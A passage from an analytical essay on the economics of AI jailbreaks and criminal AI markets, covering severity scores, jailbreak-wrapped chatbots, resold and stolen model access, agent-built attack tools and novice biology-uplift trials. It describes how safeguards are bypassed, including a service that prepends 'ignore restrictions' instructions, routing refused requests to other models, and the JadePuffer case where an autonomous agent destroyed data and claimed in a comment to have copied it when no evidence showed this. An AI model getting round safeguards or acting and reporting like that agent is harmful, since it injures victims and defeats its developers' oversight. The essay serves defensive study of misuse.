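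Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because attackers can find the flaw with any security scanner.

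If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would also get level 0. That would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour, which is to be expected because Anthropic drafted the scale in response to that dispute. The principle is still sound, because a jailbreak for something that a free model already does can't add much harm, for the same reason that attackers won't pay much for it. But the result depends on which tools count as widely available and on whether the developer has tested the technique on hard enough problems, and a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in both answers.

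The draft barely accounts for changes over time. A jailbreak that one group keeps secret gets a low score for discoverability, although a patient attacker may be saving it for a more capable model. If it leaks, its score can rise suddenly. The draft considers how long a jailbreak will last only as a reason to raise the level after scoring. A developer would therefore need to rescore the same jailbreak whenever its text leaks, a new model comes out or an open-weight model catches up.

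Nor does the draft count how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. An older scale from 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models, does. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calls this the "blast radius". The score is

How far a jailbreak goes can be scored as 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects covered + 0.3 × quality of the answers).

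In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 companies' models, 7 of 10 models overall and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95 out of 10. The score is a reasonable measure of how widely people can reuse a jailbreak, but the formula has no term for capability gain. A jailbreak that gets every model to repeat information from a library book could score close to 10.

A good scale would need to cover both reuse and capability gain. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) that the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, and support from an industry body could help companies and governments agree on what a score means.

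Agreement on severity wouldn't necessarily help developers decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws on two decades of scoring software flaws. During that time, security teams added a separate score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Such a score is useful because, as Allodi found, attackers concentrate on very few flaws. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, developers will also need to know which ones criminals use.

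## What do criminals now pay for AI models?

Sellers on criminal forums and messaging apps advertise four main kinds of AI product: jailbreaks, chatbots that supposedly answer anything, cheap access to ordinary commercial models, and attack tools with a model built in. Most of what outsiders know comes from security companies, which read the advertisements and sometimes take a product apart. An advertisement shows the asking price, but it is poor evidence that anyone pays or that the product works.

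### The first services

In *Malla*, the first systematic study of the criminal trade in AI services, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 25 that advertised such services. The 14 services behind these listings offered to write malicious code, and most also offered scam emails or fake websites. Eight charged monthly fees of about $65 to $199.

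The researchers obtained nine of the services, at least four of which ran on OpenAI's models. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose sellers promised on their websites to email access after payment, but received nothing. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT were good at producing malicious code that compiled and got past antivirus scanners.

By March 2024, only four of the nine were still available. Three had stopped working in January, when OpenAI retired the older models they used. WormGPT, the most famous service, closed in August 2023 after attention from the press and police, according to Rapid7, but its name remained in use as a brand.

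### Jailbreaks

Jailbreaks themselves seem to bring in little money. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 175,290 cybercrime forum discussions from November 2022 to July 2026. They used software to sort the discussions by topic and read several thousand of them. Forum members often asked for and shared jailbreaks. From late 2024, members complained that working jailbreaks for the main commercial models were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many switched to open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working, but found these models slower and less useful.

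A jailbreak that lasts one week falls far short of the roughly two and a half months it would need to last for an attacker to gain by saving it for a better model. Secret jailbreaks may last longer, since fewer people use them.

One hacker gave his methods away to attract customers. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a newcomer to a Russian-language forum who called himself Trim. In March 2026 he posted a detailed guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus and told readers he wanted to earn their trust. Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, dates the post to March 13. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* gives March 31, although it draws on Cato's research.

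A jailbreak is awkward to sell because it is usually text that the buyer can pass on. A seller can avoid this by keeping the jailbreak on a server and charging for the model's answers.

### "Uncensored" chatbots

Kriminal.ai works this way. It has a public website that appears in Google's results, takes payment in cryptocurrency and offers five tiers, which ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* lists:

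| Tier | Monthly price | Messages per month | Price per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | – |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| Ghost | $99.00 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

ThreatDown, a security company, found that Kriminal is a jailbreak wrapped around another company's model, which its seller denies. The website's code names xAI's Grok as the main engine and links to the page where the operators top up their xAI account. When the researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it answered Grok 4. A chatbot's answer about itself is weak evidence, and the code lists versions of Grok 3, but both point to xAI. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the evidence for Claude, which Kriminal offers for long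 documents, comes only from the code.

Kriminal adds a block of instructions to every request that tells the model to ignore its restrictions. The chatbot revealed the whole block when ThreatDown asked for it, so storing a jailbreak on a server doesn't necessarily keep it secret.

The choice of Grok fits FAR.AI's tests, in which Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break. At the average of $58 per jailbreak, a seller with 200 customers could pay for a new one with 29 cents from each. ThreatDown has good evidence of where Kriminal gets its answers, but weaker evidence on whether those answers help anyone commit a crime.

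Other sellers claim to have built their own models. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* describes MessiahGPT, which offers 50 free questions and then charges from $8 a month. Its operator claims to have trained it from scratch without ethical limits, but Trellix couldn't verify this. The claim is doubtful because Hughes and colleagues conclude that essentially nobody in the criminal underground has the money or knowledge to develop a frontier model. A small model or a renamed open-weight model would be much easier to offer.

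Researchers from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one such service, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). They found an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with instructions to pretend that it had no restrictions. It mostly summarised public articles about cybersecurity. The advertised features for scanning networks and generating viruses that change their own code didn't exist. The researchers found similar offers priced at $60 to $700.

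The security company Sophos found that Luciferus, an AI subscription sold on a hacking forum, could generate malware (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*). Ordinary models can also write some malware, so this finding doesn't show how much a subscriber gains.

### Cheap and stolen access

Many buyers want ordinary commercial models at a lower price. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* quotes an analyst at the security company Expel who says hackers still tend to prefer Claude and ChatGPT because open-weight models take more expertise and computing power to run.

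Google's analysts found sellers offering access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at up to 97% off, according to ifeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which recounts a Financial Times report. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines a discount service called Poison Claude, and ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers known as "transfer stations". Some sellers offer a login and others an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model at the key owner's expense.

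| Offer | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Largest discount that Google's analysts saw | 3% of the official price | ifeng |
| Poison Claude | 5–15% of the official price | Okta |
| Chinese transfer stations | From 10% of the official price | ChinaTalk |
| CheapAI, a reseller that promises no extra filters | 35% of the official price | Trellix |
| Claude API key from a reseller on Telegram | $4 | Maor |
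| Stolen Claude login | $0.50–$35 | Trellix |

The last row shows what a dealer pays thieves, so the final buyer presumably pays more. The dealer wants session cookies, small files that keep a user logged in and let a thief into the account without a password. The price depends on the type of subscription and how much of its allowance is left. The best subscriptions cost up to $200 a month from the developer.

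Poison Claude's operators openly say they keep prices low by gathering accounts that come with free cloud credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers, and sending their own customers' requests to Claude through these accounts. They charge 5% to 15% of the official price, so $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, and they make a profit only if a new account costs them less than that. A rival service, Ecomagent, says it uses the much larger credits that cloud and AI companies give to startups.

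These services reduce some of the cost of an attack, but they don't remove the model's safeguards, so a criminal still needs a jailbreak. An attack might cost $3,000, including $100 for an account and $200 for running the model. A reseller who provides the account and charges 10% of the official price would cut the total to $2,720, a saving of about 9%.

The effect on bans may matter more. Google's analysts found sellers who promise a free replacement login if the developer closes the first one. Someone searching for a jailbreak can lose many accounts, and this promise shifts the loss to the seller. The promise probably has a limit, though, because a seller who replaced dozens of accounts for one customer would soon lose money.

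A reseller can also hide the customer's identity from the developer, but it can see everything the customer types. Okta warns that operators could leak or sell this information. Police could also obtain a reseller's records, so cheap access may either raise or lower a criminal's chance of arrest.

Buyers can't easily tell which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers by comparing their answers with those of the official models. Eleven failed the identity check, and three others differed substantially from the real model. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when bought from Google and about 37% when bought from the resellers. *KBF* (2026), an audit that used a different method, flagged 7 of 28 offerings. The resellers in Zhang and colleagues' study serve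 academic researchers, among others. Criminals may get worse treatment because they are less able to complain.

### Making somebody else pay

The cheapest access is stolen from someone who keeps paying for it. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* gives three recent examples of what this cost the victims: $25,000 for a software architect, $600,000 for a company that tests AI, and nearly $1 million for another organisation. A stolen key that sells for a few dollars can be used to run up a huge bill, so its price is a poor measure of the harm.

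Attackers also take over AI models on badly protected servers. F5's *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security* cites a January 2026 count of 175,000 servers in 130 countries that ran the AI software Ollama and were open to the internet. Ollama mainly runs open-weight models, so most of these servers probably give attackers computing power but no frontier abilities. Servers that connect to a company's paid accounts are more valuable.

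In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an AI agent, including a jailbreak. The agent was supposed to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that earns cryptocurrency on the victims' computers. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and the model's owner would pay for all of them.

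The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most came from people looking for usable models or trying stolen keys. Symantec never let the agent run, so the agent's instructions are evidence of what the group wanted to do, but not of how often it succeeded.

### Attack tools with a model inside

In June 2026, about three months after his guide, Trim returned to the forum with a tool called AI Pentest Checker. He said it could check a website for weaknesses and produce a report in under ten minutes. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5 with 14 ordinary security tools, several of them freely available.

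Maor writes that Trim built this platform on a $4 key. In his original post, as Maor describes it, Trim told readers where to buy such keys, which is weaker evidence about what he used himself. A single cheap key would also be an unreliable basis for a business, because it stops working when its owner or the developer notices. In the same post, Trim suggested renting a server for $3 an hour to run GLM-5 without its safeguards, which doesn't depend on an account that the model's developer could shut down.

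Trim's launch looked commercial, but he offered free access to the first 50 testers and was still looking for partners to help him make money. The case shows that one person can quickly combine existing models and tools into a product, but Maor gives no sales figures, so it is unclear whether anyone bought it.

Another tool, APEX AI, costs $100 a month. A seller using that name claims it can plan a whole ransomware attack from the address of a company's website. Trellix couldn't check this, but it found an exploit, reportedly written by APEX AI, for a flaw that had been public since July 2025. In a second advertisement, possibly from a different seller, the developer says the tool works "for you, not instead of you" and discourages customers who expect finished malware from a single request. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found forum complaints about this developer, all apparently resolved.

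Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that criminal forums sell a third kind of tool, an autonomous hacking program designed to run on stolen API keys.

None of these investigators reports a seller with a working universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests. Trim said he had used a leaked copy of Fable 5's standing instructions, but his product ran on Opus 4.8. Someone with a universal jailbreak for either model might well keep it off public forums.

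### How the trade differs from exploit kits

An AI subscription costs much less than an exploit kit, whose median rent was $400 for about three weeks. But the subscription leaves far more work to the customer, who must check and use the text or code the chatbot provides, whereas a kit infected computers by itself.

The sellers' costs are different too. An extra customer cost a kit's author almost nothing, but Kriminal has to pay its suppliers for every answer, which explains why it limits messages. Stolen keys and free credits attract sellers because they remove most of this expense, making an AI service almost as cheap to run per customer as a kit.

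As part of their support, AI sellers replace blocked accounts, much as kit authors replaced blocked web addresses. Since the start of 2026, Sophos has also seen more offers to hire specialists who can use AI on a criminal's behalf. The sellers of Zeus similarly earned money by setting it up for beginners.

Fraud seems easier in the AI trade. Only well-established sellers could rent out kits on RuMarket, but Sophos found two newcomers offering access to AI, and their posts quickly attracted interest and endorsements from other forum members. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in scams offering fake access to Claude in 2026. Free trials should help buyers by letting them test a chatbot before paying, but not if the seller later switches to a cheaper model or the buyer can't tell good code from bad.

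AI sellers also depend more than exploit kit sellers did on companies that don't want their business. Exploit kits kept working on unpatched computers, but OpenAI stopped three criminal AI services at once when it retired old models, apparently without targeting the services. Kriminal reduces this risk by using several suppliers, each of which sees only part of what it does. A seller can avoid the risk completely by running an open-weight model on a private server, as APEX AI's seller offers, but then gives up the newest abilities.

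### How many people pay?

A few services have revealed something about their customers:

| Service | Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, July–September 2023 | 84 payments worth $28,325 | Public cryptocurrency records |
| The Mistral-based service in the leak | About 200 paying customers, over 4,000 registered | Analysis of the leak |
| Kriminal.ai, 2026 | 2,300 "active users", 18,400 messages | The seller's website |
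| Poison Claude, 2026 | 881 users | A status page left open by mistake |

Lin and colleagues traced payments to WormGPT through two cryptocurrency addresses and estimated its income at about $16,000 a month, a third of what Paunch reportedly earned from Blackhole. In the leaked service, only about one in 20 registered users paid.

Kriminal's own figures, if true, work out to an average of eight messages per user, which looks more like curiosity than regular criminal work. Poison Claude's status page listed 872 of its 881 users as active, which is implausible unless "active" includes everyone with an open account. Many of Poison Claude's users may be programmers who want cheap help with ordinary code. So may many customers of the Chinese transfer stations, which sell to developers who often can't buy Claude directly.

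These numbers come from services that were famous, careless or eager for publicity, so they would not include a discreet seller with ten rich customers. No police force or government agency seems to have published a count of buyers.

The forum study is the best check on claims by security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. Hughes and colleagues warn that this gives the companies a reason to present small experiments as a major trend. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes similar hype around Xanthorox, another criminal chatbot. It calls a video demonstration an advertising stunt and says alarmed security blogs added to the chatbot's mystique.

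In the forum data, no AI topic drew more than 100 new discussions in a month, and WormGPT never reached 25. The true figures are higher because the software left many discussions unsorted, but the researchers found little sign that people used criminal chatbots successfully. Most discussions were requests for free access, speculation and complaints that the code didn't work. One group that had sold a much-publicised criminal chatbot admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of a freely available model, and that anybody could get the same results with a jailbroken ChatGPT. Ordinary accounts were traded more actively than criminal chatbots.

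Hughes and colleagues could read only forums that anyone can join, so they may have missed skilled groups that buy and sell in private. They suggest that researchers track the prices of services that get around safeguards, starting with those that make fake nude images, to see whether the safeguards are working. A rising price would be a good sign, but a falling price would be harder to interpret, because sellers also cut prices when models get cheaper to run or when they find more stolen accounts.

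## Who gains most when attacks get cheaper?

The $100-a-month price of a criminal chatbot deters few would-be attackers. Novices mostly lack skill, and organised gangs lack reliable ways to turn stolen data into money. Lone attackers with a political cause lack time and helpers, while states have money and experts but could always use more experts. A cheaper jailbreak helps a group only if it eases the shortage holding that group back. A more capable model can ease the same shortage even if jailbreaks get no cheaper.

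The groups also want different things. Profits from theft pay for the next attack and attract imitators, so economics is a fairly good guide to what thieves will do, but a much poorer guide to the behavior of people who want to kill.

### Small groups of victims become worth attacking

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe a thief's decision with a simple equation:

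value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit.

An attack on many people at once pays when the total gain from all the victims exceeds the cost of the attack. An exploit for a program with 10 million users costs more to develop than one for a program with 10,000, but far less than a thousand times as much. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software and left obscure programs alone, even though those are easier to break.

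Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who spends $1,000 upfront needs at least several thousand users to expect any profit. If the break-even point is 4,000 users, the attacker makes an average of 25 cents per user, counting the many who yield nothing.

Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, to see whether a language model could lower the upfront cost. The run cost $270. The model reported 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real and 3 were serious, so each serious flaw cost $90 to find. They thought this was still too expensive for a criminal. Companies with millions of users pay an average of $501 for a report of a similar flaw, and a flaw that affects a few hundred people is worth far less.

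The $90 also leaves out human work, because the researchers had to check all 54 reports themselves. If each check takes an hour and an hour costs $50, checking adds $2,700 and the cost per serious flaw rises to $990. At 25 cents per user, the smallest group worth attacking depends heavily on who does the checking:

| Situation | Cost per serious flaw | Users needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks the model's reports | $990 | 3,960 |
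| The model checks its own reports at no extra cost | $90 | 360 |
| The same, after the price of using the model falls by 90% | $9 | 36 |

An extension with 800 users is worth $200 to the attacker, who would lose $790 in the first case and earn $110 in the second. Writing the exploit would add to the cost in every row.

In 2025 the model couldn't write and test exploits for these flaws, but Carlini and colleagues expected later models to be able to. Some attackers have since automated this work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose AI agents searched network equipment for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the equipment in a laboratory. One of these searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

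The number of victims may grow more slowly than the number of targets. Suppose programs with at least 400 users are ten times as common as programs with at least 4,000, and the same pattern holds for larger programs. If the break-even point falls from 4,000 users to 400, ten times as many programs are worth attacking, but the additional ones are small. Programs with 400 to 4,000 users together have as many users as those with 4,000 to 40,000, or those with 40,000 to 400,000. If attackers already targeted every program with 4,000 to 4 million users, the number of people at risk rises by only a third.

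These people may be harder to protect, though. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the extensions' developers, but only one developer replied and fixed the problem.

Cheap labour can also raise the profit per victim. Ransomware attackers make the same threat to everyone because reading each victim's files to find a more effective threat used to take too long. Carlini and colleagues tested whether models could do this reading, using half a million emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional scanner found about 300, of which just under 70% were correct. The scanner cost $1.50 to run, and the model cost $60 to $100.

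A stronger model read the emails of 150 employees and correctly identified one who was having an affair, information a criminal could use for blackmail. Reading the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, which is a lot to spend to find one blackmail victim. But model prices fall quickly. GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

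Thieves can also tolerate a model's mistakes. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model got something wrong, the thief loses about a tenth of the value.

### Organised criminals mainly gain labour

For an established gang, jailbreaking a model is a tiny part of the total cost of an attack. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that stole 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. FAR.AI estimates that a cyberattack jailbreak on Grok 4.5 costs $206, about 0.01% of the lower figure. Even the minimum estimate for Claude Fable 5, $14,200, would be about 1%. Most attempts bring in much less than the gang asks for, but the jailbreak would still be one of its smaller expenses.

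Some crimes don't require a jailbreak. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play fictional people. In two weeks of April 2026, about 4,700 of these characters chatted with at least 25,000 real users. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role play, and a single conversation didn't reveal how the studio made money.

Gangs use AI mostly as extra labour. Anthropic disrupted several operators whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly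 all the work.

Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report used Claude Fable or Mythos, and it involved copying Claude's abilities into another model. The gangs used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They therefore didn't need a cheap jailbreak for Anthropic's best-protected model, although one might have made their attacks more harmful.

### Cashing out, trust and habit

Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and turned it into money. This limits how much a gang can grow. Suppose breaking into networks takes 60% of a gang's working hours and AI cuts that time by 90%. Each victim then takes 46% as many hours as before, so the gang can handle about 2.2 times as many victims. Even if breaking in took no time, the gang could handle only 2.5 times as many. To grow further, it would need more people to negotiate ransoms and launder money, and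 each new member might cheat the gang or talk to the police.

Anthropic also observes that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible gains largely unchanged. Gangs can therefore afford to attack more victims, but the additional ones have less to steal.

Trust is a second limit, because both victims and criminals have reason to be suspicious. The dating studio used one real person for every three AI characters because users wanted video calls and social media contacts before they believed the app was genuine. Criminals who buy AI services are also easy to cheat. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold "cheap Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and it stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

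Habit also slows the change. The attacks in Anthropic's report used familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. A gang that already makes money this way has little reason to develop something new, as the work-averse attacker model predicts. AI can still spread if it makes the old methods faster, and researchers told Axios that this is happening. Hackers are becoming more comfortable adding AI to their existing routines and are less inclined to automate an attack from scratch.

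The cases show what some gangs can do, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much AI-assisted crime there is. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and acknowledges that they aren't typical. It also sees only what people do with its own models. Hughes and colleagues found little sign that members of open forums used criminal chatbots successfully, but gangs like these have no need to discuss their work there. It would also be hard to get a reliable count from victims, because a company that loses its data usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands.

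### A ransomware attack run by an agent

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from start to finish. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer, and the agent's own commands revealed that it was a language model.

The agent got into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. This server was probably a decoy, because Clark mentions text that somebody planted there for an intruder to read. The agent searched it for passwords and keys, then attacked a second server that held a company's working database. When a login it had created failed, it found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds. It issued more than 600 batches of commands, many with comments explaining its aims, which people rarely write in throwaway code.

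The attack was badly flawed as extortion. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim probably couldn't have recovered the records by paying. It then deleted whole databases. In a code comment, the agent claimed that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

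The payment address appears throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation as an example, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark can't tell whether it belonged to the attacker.

In the equation above, JadePuffer kept the cost low but reduced the likely profit to almost nothing. The victim's loss was still as real as in a competent attack, so cheap agents may increase damage faster than they increase criminal income.

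Clark concludes that running ransomware no longer takes more skill than running an agent. A colleague at Sysdig told Axios that somebody with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. A beginner could plausibly cause the same destruction, but the case doesn't show that a beginner could make money from it. Axios attributes the attack to a single hacker, but Clark doesn't identify who was behind the agent or how skilled they were. He also doesn't know how the agent got the administrator's password for the second server, which may have been the hardest step. The security company Expel took a calmer view in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), and one of its analysts pointed out to Axios that the agent had failed to make the data recoverable.

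Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that in July 2026 the attacker re-entered the same Langflow server with purpose-built ransomware that targeted about 180 file types, including trained AI models. An attacker who can try again cheaply has a chance to correct mistakes like the lost key.

A jailbreak may account for much of what a novice spends on an attack, especially if the novice uses stolen access to the model and has no other expenses. But lack of money rarely stops a novice. An experienced extortionist would have checked that the key was safe before deleting anything, while a beginner might not know to check. A cheaper jailbreak for the same agent would not make up for this inexperience, though a better agent could by making fewer mistakes.

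### Attackers who don't want money

Attackers with a political aim don't need to cash out. According to Anthropic, a single French-speaking hacker used Claude in the spring of 2026 against European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacker ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners paid for the model.

The hacker tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14 of them. With Claude's help, the hacker found a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and used it on at least four sites. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker combined stolen records with older leaks to create a dark-web service where anyone could search by name for people connected to a political movement.

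An attacker who only wants to publish stolen data doesn't need money mules, negotiators or customers. If AI takes over most of the technical work, few other obstacles remain, so cheaper attacks probably extend this attacker's reach more than a gang's. The cost of breaking a model's safeguards also matters more to someone with a small budget, though stolen keys and weakly guarded models can keep it low.

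This is one case, and Anthropic doesn't establish what the hacker could have done without AI. The hacker built a custom tool to find the stolen keys, which suggests more than a beginner's knowledge, although Claude may have helped build it. Lower costs don't give anyone a political cause, but they let people who already have one do more. The number of such attackers also depends on how many people feel strongly enough to spend a month on a campaign.

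### States

The price of a jailbreak hardly matters to a state. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues expected the models of the time to add little to sophisticated state attacks, because states already had the resources they needed. Cases that Anthropic reported later suggest that models do help states, mainly by saving their experts' time.

One operator, whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine. AI agents monitored whether security products had started to detect the operator's malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected again. Skilled programmers used to do this work, and even a well-funded intelligence service has a limited number of them.

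States can also work around safeguards without a jailbreak. Anthropic found a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries, including some at military institutions, access to Claude. When the platform's developers expected Claude to refuse a request, they sent it to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

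Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could have helped with either medicine or weapons, and it doesn't allege that the scientists intended harm. In one case, a researcher studying bird flu used two of the weakest Claude models because the classifiers blocked the most dangerous work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models provided mostly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

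Researchers at state institutions already have laboratories, training and access to biological materials, so they could get further with a capable model than a novice could. But a state that wanted a biological weapon would still weigh the risks of discovery and retaliation, and a cheaper jailbreak would not change either risk. In a 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

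### Why market logic fits mass-casualty weapons badly

Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm from each success. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs a victim $10,000. The expected loss is $5 million a year. If attacks get cheaper and attempts rise by 10%, about 550 will succeed instead of 500. Banks and police can notice and respond to such a change.

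Suppose that five groups or individuals make a serious attempt at a biological weapon in a decade. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a success kills a million people. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths per decade, but there is a 99.5% chance that every attempt fails. If AI raises each attempt's chance of success to 1 in 100, the expected toll rises to 50,000 deaths, but there is still a 95% chance that every attempt fails. A decade without a successful attempt would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the risk had increased tenfold.

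These numbers are invented, but they show why a theory based on averages is of limited use. Most of the expected harm comes from very few people, so one additional competent attacker may matter more than a thousand incompetent ones. Somebody who wants to build a weapon will also find it hard to learn from experience, because they may get only one serious attempt, while a thief who fails can try something else the next day.

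Unlike the developer of an exploit kit, a seller of jailbreaks for biological weapons would have few customers to share the cost and would attract far more attention from the police. Attackers could still benefit from a jailbreak developed for another purpose, since some jailbreaks work in several domains.

The cost of breaking a model's safeguards is probably a modest part of the total cost of a biological weapon, which also requires equipment, materials and months of work. But it can still stop someone at the start, because universal jailbreaks for biology are hard to find, and a person with little money or patience may give up after a few weeks of refusals. Safeguards only have to discourage a few people to be worth a great deal, provided the model would otherwise have made a difference to them.

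### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on that question comes from an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave all of them access to a well-equipped laboratory and the internet for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They also gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

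The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody told them how to do these or which materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to testing what novices would gain from a free jailbreak.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
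|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Rate the researchers had planned for, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and forecasters predicted, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. AI may have helped people grow cells, but the difference was statistically significant only among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Participants with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far.

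So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

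The result is surprising because models were already doing well on written tests. METR (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices also gain far more from models on computer-based tasks than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models answered about four times as accurately as those without. But they did worse than the models alone, so they were not using the models' full ability.

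Hong and colleagues saw similar difficulties. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, errors that beginners have trouble noticing. Participants with AI ordered their first materials sooner but didn't choose the right ones more often. Much of the work also depended on physical skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

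Unlike the trial's participants, a real attacker would need to supply their own laboratory and materials and combine the steps into a complete project. But a determined attacker might also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks and become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Laboratory skill is also only part of what an attack requires. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Their forecast concerns something nobody has observed, but it suggests that they expect other obstacles to remain.

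### What newer models may change

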